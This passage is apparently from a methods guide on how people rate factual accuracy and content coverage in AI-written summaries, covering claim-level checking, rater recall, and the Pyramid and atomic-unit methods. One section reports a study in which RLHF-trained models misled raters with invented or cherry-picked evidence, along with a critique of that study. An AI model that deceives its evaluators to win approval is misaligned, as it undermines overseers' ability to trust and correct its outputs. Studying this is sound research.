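4. The score is the number of supported statements divided by the number of all statements.

Each biography had 26 to 41 statements, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check. At wages of $15 to $25 an hour, that is roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work. Two people labelled a tenth of the texts and agreed on 96% of the statements by InstructGPT, 90% by ChatGPT and 88% by Perplexity, which searched the web. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement.

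How raters treat irrelevant statements affects the score. In one biography, an actress's appearance in a certain show was unsupported, so raters marked the next statement, that the show was on television, as irrelevant. This avoids giving credit for a true detail that depends on a false one. But irrelevant statements stay in the total and lower the score just as errors do. The published label counts imply that excluding them would have raised Perplexity's score from 71.5% to about 85% and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%. Perplexity often copied search results unrelated to the person, a problem that arguably belongs under a relevance criterion.

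Outputs with few statements can also score well, so Min and colleagues recommend reporting how many statements each system makes and how often it declines to answer.

In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to summaries of 26 new novels. Paying raters to read the novels would have been too expensive, so the team hired 14 people who said they had already read them for pleasure. GPT-4 split each summary into about 24 claims on average. For each claim, the reader chose one of four labels (faithful, unfaithful, partial support or can't verify), gave a reason and quoted evidence from the book where possible. Labeling the five summaries of one novel took about 11 hours, or more than five minutes per claim, and cost $200.

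Readers spent part of the time looking for quotations. One reader could tell at once whether a claim about a theme was true but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Half of the unfaithful claims the team analysed required indirect reasoning to refute, because no single passage contradicted them. For books, the designer should therefore ask raters for a quotation where one exists and otherwise accept a written reason.

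Splitting a summary into claims can also hide errors. Kim and colleagues told the model to make every claim understandable without the summary, which includes replacing pronouns with names. If the splitter changes the unexplained "they" in the vaccine example to "scientists", the error disappears before a rater sees it. Showing raters the original summary beside the claims lets them catch such cases and notice content that the splitter left out.

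### Marked spans and disputed cases

Raters can also mark the exact words that are wrong. They read the summary beside the source, select the faulty words and label them, ideally with the passage that shows the error. Accurate text needs no marks, so this method is efficient when errors are rare. But the designer cannot tell whether a rater checked an unmarked sentence or skipped it, and two raters may select different words for the same error. The designer therefore needs a rule for matching marks, such as counting two overlapping marks as one error.

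*FaithBench* (2025) collects summaries on which automatic checkers disagreed, and has raters mark spans and give each one a graded label. Raters call a span unwanted if it contradicts the source or adds something that neither the source nor general knowledge supports. They call it benign if the source lacks it but a reader would accept it as true or reasonable. A third label, questionable, is for cases on which careful people could disagree.

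When Min and colleagues examined their raters' disagreements, about 70% concerned statements that were open to debate, and 21% were mistakes. In one case, raters disagreed about whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer", since he had produced a single music video. More training would not resolve this, but a rule about misleading though literally true statements might.

A study that labels some cases as disputed needs a rule for counting them. In *FABLES*, 71.5% of the claims by GPT-3.5 were faithful, against 68.7% of those by Mixtral. If partly supported claims also count as faithful, Mixtral leads by 85.9% to 84.6%. A good way to report this is to calculate the error rate twice, once counting disputed cases as errors and once counting them as correct. If the ranking of the two systems changes, the study hasn't shown which is more accurate.

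### The strict rule and the average

A summary is faithful under the *strict rule* only if every part of it is. Its score under the *average* is the share of its parts that are right. A summary with one wrong sentence out of three fails the strict rule and scores 67% on the average. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) note in *Averaging Bias* that most datasets of faithfulness labels assume the strict rule, but they doubt that raters who give one verdict per summary follow it.

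The strict rule discards a lot of information when errors are common. Min and colleagues show two biographies, one with 66.7% of its statements supported and the other with 10%. Both fail. It also penalizes length. If each sentence is right with probability p, independently of the others, a summary of n sentences is free of errors with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95:

| Sentences | Summaries with no error | Average share of correct sentences |
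|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 95% |
| 8 | 66% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |

Lengths of three and eight sentences are realistic, since summaries averaged 3.3 and 8.5 sentences in two of the collections that Zhang and colleagues examined. The effect is stronger for claims than for sentences. Claude 3 Opus, the most accurate system in *FABLES*, had 91% faithful claims and about 23 claims per summary. If its errors were independent, only about one summary in nine would pass the strict rule.

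Errors cluster because one misunderstanding can spoil several sentences, so more summaries are error-free than the formula predicts by assuming independent errors. Factors other than length also affect how many summaries contain errors. In FRANK, 92% of the one-sentence summaries from XSum contained an error, compared with 43% of the longer ones from CNN/DailyMail, which stay closer to the article's wording.

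The average has the opposite weakness, because padding improves it. If a system adds three correct sentences to the summary with one error in its three sentences, the score rises from 67% to 83%, although the error is still there. A plain count of errors doesn't reward padding, but it favours short outputs. All these problems are smaller when outputs are similar in length. Where lengths differ, the report should give the share of error-free outputs, the average and the number of errors per output.

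### How serious an error is

The strict rule treats every error as fatal, and an average gives each claim the same weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the biography method, also weights claims equally. Sorting errors by type doesn't show how serious they are, because a wrong date is a circumstance error whether it concerns a painter's first exhibition or the next dose of a medicine. Dai and colleagues criticize FRANK's error types on similar grounds, since linguistic categories help developers see how a system fails but may not match what bothers its readers.

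Raters should judge severity in a separate question, based on what the reader will do with the text. Two levels are enough for most studies. An error is serious if it would change a reader's main conclusion or lead to a harmful decision, and minor otherwise. Krishna and colleagues point out that some content in medical summaries is always critical, such as the patients, the treatment and the outcome, so the instructions can list it in advance. They also warn that importance depends on the individual reader and is hard to define across fields. Raters will probably disagree more about severity than about whether something is an error.

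Raters should mark errors before they grade their severity. Otherwise they may leave out errors that seem too small to mention, and nobody can later apply a stricter standard to the same data.

### Using accuracy to choose the best output

Three invented outputs for one source text, A, B and C, show how error marks can determine which output wins. Readers who have not seen the marks rank B first, then A, then C.

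| Output | Claims | Minor errors | Serious errors | Share of claims correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 3 | 0 | 92.5% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| C | 16 | 2 | 0 | 87.5% |

B has the fewest errors, but A has the largest share of correct claims. C wins if outputs are ranked by how serious their errors are, because its two errors are minor. A wins if outputs with any serious error are excluded and the rest are ranked by reader preference. No output wins under the strict rule, because each contains an error.

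Preferring the output with the fewest errors is reasonable when outputs are of similar length and their errors matter about equally. When severity varies, the designer can weight the errors before adding them up, but the weights are a judgement. For example, if output B has one serious error and output C has two minor ones, C has the better score, 2 points to 5, when a serious error counts as five minor ones. They tie when it counts as two.

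Excluding outputs for errors avoids having to weight the errors, but a single mark can decide the result. If one rater wrongly marks an error as serious, the best output can be excluded, and if an error is missed, a dangerous output can win. It is safer to have a second person check every mark that would exclude an output, and to recheck the winner for unmarked errors. A limit of two errors is harder on long outputs, while a requirement that at least 90% of claims be correct would let a 40-claim report through with four errors. A limit of zero serious errors means the same to a reader at any length, though longer outputs have more chances to break it.

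*FRSUM* had raters mark the factual errors in two summaries and then judge which was more informative, with "equal" as an option. Recording these judgments separately shows whether a system's summaries are more informative but less accurate.

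## Which factual errors raters miss and what reduces the misses

Every method of scoring accuracy depends on raters noticing the errors. Suppose some summaries contain 200 statements, 20 of them false. A rater marks 20 statements as errors, but only 12 of these are false and the other 8 are correct. Two figures describe the result:

recall = true errors found / all true errors = 12/20 = 60%

precision = true errors found / all marks = 12/20 = 60%

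The rater reports exactly the right number of errors despite missing 8 and inventing 8.

Such mistakes make real differences between systems look smaller. The rater wrongly marked 8 of 180 correct statements, or 4.4%. If a second system makes 10 errors in 200 statements, the same rater finds 6 of them and wrongly marks about 8 correct statements. The second system then has 14 marked errors and the first has 20, although the second made half as many errors. If the first system is so persuasive that the rater finds only 5 of its 20 errors, its total falls to 13 and it looks more accurate than the second. An assertive tone had this kind of effect on the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

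### How many errors people miss and invent

To measure recall, researchers need a nearly complete list of the errors. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, built one by having several groups check the same texts. Language models wrote 96 summaries of 32 amateur short stories from Reddit, each usually less than a page long. Three Upwork freelancers judged the summaries sentence by sentence, and a summary failed if two of them marked the same sentence. Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed every disagreement. Three other freelancers judged whole summaries after reading possible errors suggested by GPT-4. The researchers combined the results and classified 60 summaries as unfaithful and 36 as faithful.

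| Raters | Unfaithful summaries found, of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly failed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The two zeros follow from the method, because the team counted a summary as unfaithful if either of the first two groups failed it. The 60 is a minimum, since all three groups may have missed the same errors.

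The first group missed 25 of the 60 errors, even though its chance-corrected agreement was 0.85, which would normally count as excellent. In one story, a narrator lures a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day to kill her and eat her heart. The summary said he dreamed of finding love, and the sentence-by-sentence raters accepted it. Other errors concerned small details. For example, one summary said the same man rejects and insults the main character, but in the story his husband delivers the insult.

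Professional knowledge doesn't prevent people from missing factual errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarizes a 2025 study in which doctors reviewed AI-written draft replies to patients. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the drafts with errors. They were answering messages, not rating texts, so they may have checked less closely than a rater would.

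In *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025), false marks were a larger problem than missed errors. The study covered hotel highlights, which are one-line advertisements that a language model writes from a hotel's description. In 496 highlights, 124 crowd workers marked any words that contradicted the description, were missing from it or were used out of context. Each worker also judged two highlights with obvious errors as attention checks, one of which promised views across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% of the workers passed, despite three pilot studies and a bonus for passing.

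Experts from the travel company trivago then examined 60 of the marks and found no error in 32, so precision in this sample was 47%. The sample probably includes marks by workers who failed the checks, because 124 workers judging eight highlights each would give exactly the two judgements per highlight that the study reports. Marks by workers who passed might be more reliable. The study also reports that 42% of highlights contained an error, but that figure includes the false marks and omits any errors that both workers missed.

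### Do raters forgive one error in a good summary?

A rater who accepts a summary containing an error may have missed the error, or noticed it and decided that the summary was good enough. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters who give one verdict on a whole summary often accept it if most of its sentences are right, even when the definition requires all of them to be. They call this averaging bias. In their example, each of a summary's three sentences is labeled 1 if faithful and 0 if not, and only the second is wrong. The strict verdict is the lowest label, 0, but a person often labels such a summary 1, which is closer to the mean of 0.67.

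To see whether this happens regularly, the team used four existing datasets in which each summary has one label, faithful or unfaithful. Five small and medium-sized language models labeled each sentence separately. For each model, the team correlated the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels with the dataset's labels. If raters follow the strict rule and the models make no mistakes, the minimum should match the dataset's labels perfectly and the mean should not. If the mean fits as well or better, the raters were probably not following the rule.

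Model errors could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three sentences by only a third. The team calculated how often the models could be wrong before strict raters would appear to be averaging. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and the other two datasets had no limit below 50%. On a hand-labelled sample of 100 summaries, the models' error rates ranged from 10% to 29%, and each was below the limit for its dataset.

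The team also looked for summaries labelled faithful in which all five models had flagged a sentence, and checked some of the flagged sentences by hand.

| Dataset | Models for which the mean fits better | Share of "faithful" summaries with a sentence flagged by all five | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN, news summaries | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other, mostly answers to questions | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
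| DiverSumm, summaries of long or multiple texts | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval, news summaries | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The result looks strongest for AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but HaluEval's summary labels are not human judgements. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, took human-written summaries from CNN/DailyMail, assumed that they were faithful, and had ChatGPT write a plausible false version of each. People labelled only a separate set of 5,000 chatbot answers. The 24 confirmed errors therefore show that reference summaries contain mistakes, but they are not evidence about what raters miss. Zhang and colleagues describe how the labels were produced in an appendix but still count HaluEval as evidence of bias in human labels.

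The labels in the other datasets also have mixed origins. Many began as marks on words, sentences or claims, which later researchers converted into one label per summary. Raters scored whole summaries for only 399 of the 1,017 examples in AggreFact-CNN and 180 of the 563 in DiverSumm, the two datasets with the weaker results. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the hand-checked sentences were fragments or too unclear to judge. For two of the models on that dataset, the maximum, which accepts a text if even one sentence is right, fit the labels best. Hardly any rater would follow that rule, so the fit suggests that the models flagged too many correct sentences.

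The check on the models' accuracy is also less secure than the paper's main text suggests. The main text states that the confidence intervals for the error rates stay below the limits, but in the appendix, the intervals for AggreFact-CNN have upper bounds between 22% and 26% for all five models, above the limit of 17.5%.

Even a reliable correlation with the mean would not show that raters forgive errors. Suppose a rater follows the strict rule but notices each wrong sentence only 60% of the time. The rater will accept 40% of summaries with one wrong sentence, 16% of those with two and 6% of those with three. The labels then correlate with the share of correct sentences, although the rater never knowingly accepts an error. The difference matters for study design because clearer instructions can stop raters from forgiving errors but do little to help raters notice them.

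The weak results don't rule out rater error either. In the team's simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean's correlation with the labels was only 0.03 higher than the minimum's when 60% of the labels came from averaging. A follow-up gives better evidence that people accept text with errors, because people had labelled individual sentences. The team split about 10,000 sentences from two datasets into claims and had the same five models check each claim. All five models flagged at least one unsupported claim in 13.9% of the accepted sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. A manual check of ten flagged sentences from each dataset confirmed errors in four and five, respectively. This suggests that roughly one accepted sentence in twenty contained an error, though the estimate rests on only 20 checked cases.

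These errors were small changes in mostly correct sentences. One sentence gave a resolution's number as 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. Another reported unanimous support when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it", and a third presented a recommendation as a decision.

### Long sources, short time limits and persuasive text

Schmidtová and colleagues ran their study separately for shorter and longer hotel descriptions. False marks were more common with the longer ones, so long sources can lower raters' precision as well as their recall. They suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as missing, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

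A short time limit makes checking even harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Most people would need about 15 minutes just to read the passage. In a second task, ten students had ten minutes to test a computer program. The study did not test other time limits, so it doesn't show how much extra time would have helped.

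The main question was whether training a model to please people makes its errors harder to find. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve of, with approval usually predicted automatically. Raters judged outputs from before and after this training, and the answers came with arguments for why they were right. The table covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

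| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. Their arguments were more consistent and used invented or cherry-picked evidence that raters found convincing. Raters spent at least as much time on these outputs as on those from before training, so lack of effort does not explain the higher approval.

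Later work casts doubt on the explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and encouraged models to exploit the reward. They corrected one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claim, though they acknowledge in a longer version of the critique that this evidence is not comprehensive. It is therefore unsettled whether ordinary training makes models more misleading. But the bugs concern the training, and raters still approved between 41% and 70% of the wrong answers to reading questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so raters would have approved about half of the wrong ones by guessing.

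These results are a reason for designers to base the time limit on how long checking takes in a pilot, not on how long the output takes to read. When the approval rate of a system trained on human preferences rises, designers should compare the rise with the results of a careful check of a sample of outputs.

### Judging one sentence at a time

Judging single sentences forces a rater to give each one a verdict, and it leaves less room for forgiving an error because the rest of the summary is good. It also produces steadier scores, as Krishna and colleagues found with clauses. The evidence that it reveals more errors is weaker. Before their main experiment, Subbiah and colleagues had four Upwork freelancers judge whole summaries, and these raters accepted 64% of them. The freelancers who worked sentence by sentence accepted 63.5%. (Workers from Mechanical Turk had accepted 97%, so the choice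 of raters made a far greater difference.)

The two methods are hard to compare because they used different rules for failing a summary. When raters judged whole summaries, a summary failed if two of four rejected it for any reason, while the sentence method required two of three to mark the same sentence. Raters using the sentence method could therefore have found more errors and still failed the same number of summaries. If the budget allows, raters can judge claims instead of sentences, which should help them catch errors like the wrong resolution number.

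### Showing source passages and asking for quotations

If raters miss or invent errors because they can't find the right passage, a tool can find it for them. In the best test of this, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers check the real-world accuracy of sentences written by Google's model Gemini. A second model searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Ten groups of workers saw different parts of this material, or none of it. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the checking model was unsure and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

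Workers without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly, and those who saw the search results and quotations judged 73.3% correctly. No other form of help significantly improved accuracy over working alone. The quotations helped when the model's hidden verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations had no clear effect, so selecting the quotations seems to matter.

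When the team later tested the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, quotations no longer helped with the difficult sentences. The raters' unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. A designer who plans to use experienced raters should therefore test the tool on them and not on beginners.

Two other fact-checking studies support showing evidence before opinions. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared retrieved passages with explanations by ChatGPT and found that people relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people followed wrong advice no more often when it came with an explanation quoting the relevant evidence than when it came with no explanation. But the paper warns that passages chosen selectively or taken out of context could still be very persuasive.

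In a summary evaluation, the tool would highlight passages in the source text. Raters still need the whole source on screen, because the tool may miss the passage that supports a statement or a later one that contradicts it. In the Valentine's Day story, the opening lines alone would have supported the wrong summary.

Asking raters to quote a passage as proof follows the same logic, but the evidence for it is indirect. Subbiah and colleagues required a written reason for every marked sentence but did not test that requirement separately. The effect also depends on which verdict needs proof. If raters must quote a passage only when they mark an error, each mark takes extra work, so they may mark fewer. They also have no passage to quote when a statement is unsupported. Requiring a quotation for every statement they accept would target missed errors directly, but it takes much longer, so it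 suits the statements that matter most, such as doses, dates and sums of money.

### Second readers and planted errors

A second reader can find errors that the first one missed, but the gain depends on how the designer combines their marks. Take the rater from the beginning, who finds 60% of errors and wrongly marks 4.4% of correct statements. If other raters are equally good and make their mistakes independently, the expected results for the same 200 statements are these:

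| What counts as an error | True errors found, of 20 | False marks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's mark | 12 | 8 | 60% | 60% |
| A mark by either of two raters | 16.8 | 15.6 | 84% | 52% |
| A mark by both of two raters | 7.2 | 0.4 | 36% | 95% |
| Marks by at least two of three | 13.0 | 1.0 | 65% | 93% |

A majority vote removes most false marks but adds little recall. To find as many errors as possible, the designer can have a third person check every statement that either rater marked. In this example, that would be about 32 statements instead of 200.

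Real raters are less independent than this, because a subtle error is hard for everyone to spot. Voting still helped in the study by Jain and colleagues. With quotations on the screen, single workers judged 75.1% of the difficult sentences correctly, while the majority verdict was correct for 84.5%.

Comparing two groups of raters also gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries both missed. In *STORYSUMM*, the freelancers who worked sentence by sentence marked 35 summaries as unfaithful. The researchers marked 43, including 24 of the freelancers' 35, or 69%. If the researchers found the same share of all unfaithful summaries, there were about 43/0.69 = 63 in total, about 9 more than the 54 the two groups found together. The true number is probably higher, since errors that one group missed were likely to be hard for the other to find.

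A designer can measure recall more directly by changing facts in some correct outputs and counting how many of these planted errors raters find. If raters find 12 of 20 planted errors and also mark 30 confirmed natural ones, the estimated total number of natural errors is 30/0.6 = 50. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 38 to 78.

The estimate is also reliable only if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. An obvious error, such as a river view in the wrong country, tests whether a worker is paying attention but reveals little about whether they would catch subtle errors. The method used to build HaluEval can produce more realistic errors. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT write two false versions of each text and then choose the more plausible one. A designer who uses this method should check that the rest of each altered output is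 correct and exclude altered outputs from the systems' scores.

### Suggestions from a model

A model that points out possible errors can raise recall more than the other aids, but it also leads raters to mark errors that are not there. In *STORYSUMM*, the freelancers who read GPT-4's suggestions found more of the unfaithful summaries than any other group, but they also marked 15 faithful ones as unfaithful. In one story, a woman curses the narrator's father through his daughter, who suffers the consequences. GPT-4 suggested that the summary was wrong to call the daughter a victim, and the freelancers agreed. Subbiah and colleagues therefore recommend such suggestions when finding every error matters, as long as someone reviews the marks afterwards.

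A model's verdict can also make raters miss errors. In the study by Jain and colleagues, workers who saw the model's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but they did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out. Among the more practised raters, showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together lowered overall accuracy. Warnings that the model could be mistaken did not prevent this.

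Dividing the work between the model and the workers gave better results than sharing it. Jain and colleagues accepted the model's verdict when it was confident and used the majority verdict of workers who were given quotations for the 280 difficult sentences. This method judged 91.3% of all sentences correctly, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for a majority of unaided workers. It works only if the model's confidence predicts its accuracy well, which the designer has to test on sentences with known answers.

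Raters should record their own verdict before they see a model's, as the experts did in Hwang and colleagues' study. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Saving both verdicts also shows how many errors the model helped raters find and how many mistaken marks it led them to make. The same procedure has to apply to every system in the comparison, because suggestions for only one system's outputs would reveal more of its errors and make it look less accurate than the others.

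## Measuring how much of the important content is covered

Unlike a false statement, an omission isn't visible on the page, so a rater has to know what the text should have included to notice it. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) observe in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that every statement in a summary can be true while the summary lacks a decision, a condition or a number that the reader needs.

Omissions are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 machine-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. In another review, of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had invented statements.

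Experts also disagree about what counts as an omission. Lin and colleagues built a tool that suggests which sentences from a hospital record a summary should have covered. Two doctors reviewed 250 of its suggestions. At least one confirmed 141 as meaningful omissions, but both confirmed only 71. These counts imply a chance-corrected agreement of 0.43 to 0.47. Agreement was higher (0.65) when two clinicians judged only whether a summary reflected a given sentence, whatever its importance. The doctors also had an easier job than most raters because the tool showed them where to look. Without it, they would have had to read about 580 sentences per patient to find the omissions.

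### Three standards

Judging coverage requires deciding what content is important and checking whether the output includes it. The available standards differ in who decides what is important.

| Standard | What the rater does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own sense of what matters | Reads the source text and scores the output | Raters differ about importance, and the score doesn't show what is missing |
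| Content units from reference summaries | Checks which facts from human-written summaries the output conveys | The list inherits the choices of whoever wrote the summaries |
| A list of required points | Checks which points on a prepared list the output conveys | Everything depends on who writes the list, and for which reader |

Good instructions can make a rater's sense of what is important less vague. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, who compared human summaries with those of 2026 models, defined key information as "points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential", though each rater still has to imagine what that reader would think.

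With either kind of list, someone decides in advance what is important, and the raters only do the matching. *Not Worth Mentioning?* (Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine, 2026) measured how consistently people match. Annotators marked which clauses of a text a summary mentioned, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.65. Agreement rose to 0.84 when the researchers counted only direct matches and treated clauses with the same content as interchangeable.

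*The Sum of All Summaries* (Ai, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) compared matching with direct judgements of importance, using language models rather than people. When two models chose the most important clauses of a document directly, their choices overlapped with a score of 0.64, where 1 means identical choices. When they matched a given summary to the clauses behind it, the score was 0.77. Some improvement was to be expected, because a summary narrows the choice.

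### The Pyramid method

Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, introduced the Pyramid method, which builds a list from several human summaries:

1. Several people summarize the same source text.
2. Annotators look for facts that recur across the summaries. Each fact is a *content unit*, at most a clause long, however the writers worded it.
3. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. Facts found in only one summary get a weight of 1.
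4. Annotators mark the units that an output conveys. The score is the total weight of these units divided by the largest total possible with the same number of units.

In one example, four people summarized articles about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three wrote that the accusation was made in 1991, so that unit has a weight of 3. The pyramid method is named for the usual distribution of units, with a few at the top that everyone mentions and many at the bottom that only one person mentions.

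Suppose four reference summaries yield two units of weight 4, three of weight 3, five of weight 2 and nine of weight 1. An output conveys six facts: one of weight 4, two of weight 3, one of weight 2, one of weight 1, and one that isn't in the pyramid and counts as 0. Its total is 13. The six highest-weighted units total 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 19, so the score is 13/19, or about 0.68.

This score rewards choosing important facts but doesn't penalize an output for including few. An output with a single fact of weight 4 would score 1. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) therefore added a version that divides by the highest total possible with the number of facts in an average reference. The references in the example contain nine facts on average, and the nine highest weights total 25, so the output scores 13/25 = 0.52. The newer version also takes less work, because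 annotators don't need to count the facts that match nothing in the pyramid. In a 2005 trial with 27 summaries for each topic, it separated systems better and was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes.

#### How many references

Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles. They scored pairs of summaries against pyramids of different sizes and compared the results with those from nine references.

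| References | Any wrong conclusion about a pair | Better summary scored as worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

The middle column includes milder errors, such as finding a difference between two equally informative summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau recommend using four or five references. Their evidence covers only three topics and 100-word summaries. Larger pyramids also agree better with the nine-reference result partly because they share more references with it.

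A small pyramid can be very misleading, as it was for one of the topics, a crisis at Philippine Airlines. With three references each, four human summaries scored 0.76, 0.67, 0.59 and 0.43. With nine, the same summaries scored 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63, which reversed their order. The summary that fell from first to last had left out four facts that most writers considered worth including, among them the president's part in ending a strike. Those facts had little weight when only the original three references were used.

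### Atomic content units

Building a pyramid is laborious. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) simplified the method by using one reference per source text and giving all content units equal weight. These *atomic content units* are short statements, each containing one fact and only the context needed to understand it. For each sentence of the reference, the annotator first writes a unit for the main fact, then one for each further detail.

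The researchers wrote the units themselves, which took two to five minutes per reference. Crowd workers then saw an output, the reference and the list of units, and decided for each unit whether the output conveyed it. They didn't have to read the source text, and the researchers used the same list for every system.

Here is an invented reference of 40 words:

"The town council voted 7 to 2 to close Mill Bridge to cars from June. Buses and cyclists can still cross. Shop owners opposed the plan because they fear losing trade. The council will review the closure after a year."

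| Unit | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close Mill Bridge to cars | yes | yes |
| The vote was 7 to 2 | no | no |
| The closure starts in June | yes | yes |
| Buses can still cross | yes | yes |
| Cyclists can still cross | yes | yes |
| Shop owners opposed the plan | yes | yes |
| Shop owners fear losing trade | no | no |
| The council will review the closure after a year | no | yes |

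Summary A reads: "Mill Bridge will close to cars in June after a council vote. Buses and cyclists can still use it, but shop owners object." It conveys five of the eight units, so it scores 5/8 = 0.625. Summary B has 80 words. It also mentions the review, but its other additions are filler about the bridge's history and the length of the meeting. It scores 6/8 = 0.75 and ranks above Summary A.

#### Correcting for length

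To stop filler from costing nothing, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues multiply the score of any output longer than the reference by a penalty:

corrected score = score × exp((1 − output length / reference length) / α)

An output keeps its score if it isn't longer than the reference. B is twice as long as the reference, so its penalty is exp(−1/α). A smaller α makes the penalty harsher. The team chose α separately for each collection so that the corrected scores no longer correlated with length.

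| α | Collection for which the team used it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | XSum | 0.625 | 0.61 |
| 2 | CNN/DailyMail | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | SamSum, summaries of chat conversations | 0.625 | 0.10 |

A now wins in every case, but B's score depends heavily on a number that has little to do with B. With α at 2, B would still win if it had 54 words or fewer. Like any adjustment for length, the formula can also penalize useful content.

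The correction also changed real rankings. Of 12 systems on CNN/DailyMail, the one with the shortest summaries rose from last place to fifth. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also recommend treating length as a separate quality, so that readers can weigh it against coverage themselves.

### Four ways of asking about the same summaries

The resulting collection contains about 22,000 annotated summaries from 28 systems, 12 for CNN/DailyMail and 8 each for XSum and SamSum. Agreement between workers (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75, compared with 0.49 among the crowd workers for *SummEval*.

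For 100 of the CNN/DailyMail articles, the team had workers from the same pool score the 12 systems' summaries from 1 to 5 in three other ways. In one, they saw only the summaries and judged how good each seemed. In another, they read the article and judged how well each summary captured its key points. In the last, they judged how similar each summary was in content to the reference. The table gives the agreement between workers and the correlations between the systems' average scores. The unit scores are corrected for length, and their agreement figure comes from the whole collection.

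| What workers judged | Agreement | Correlation with summary alone | With article | With reference | With length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 0.35 | – | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.83 |
| Summary and article | 0.22 | 0.93 | – | −0.25 | 0.88 |
| Summary and reference | 0.27 | −0.06 | −0.25 | – | −0.55 |
| Content units | 0.75 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.76 | −0.30 |

Reading the article hardly changed which systems the workers favoured. The team also compared individual scores from four workers who had each judged about 20 articles. A worker's scores with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other workers' scores for the same task. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues conclude that judgements of coverage without a fixed standard partly reflect people's general preferences about summaries, including a preference for longer ones.

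The individual scores support that conclusion better than the table does. Across the 12 systems, length correlates at about 0.76 with the uncorrected unit scores, so workers who preferred longer summaries may have been responding partly to real coverage. The table can't show this because the correction was designed to remove the effect of length. Correlations over 12 systems are also imprecise. The −0.09 correlation between the article-based scores and the unit scores is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.5.

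A smaller comparison included two language models that had not been trained specifically on this collection, T0 and GPT-3.

| Summaries | Summary alone | With article | With reference | Units conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 27% |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 37% |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 43% |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 30% |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | – |

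GPT-3 ranked first under the two methods that don't use a reference summary and last under the two that use one. BART and BRIO were trained on CNN/DailyMail references and had learned what those references usually include. That knowledge raises their reference-based scores, whether or not readers want the same content selected.

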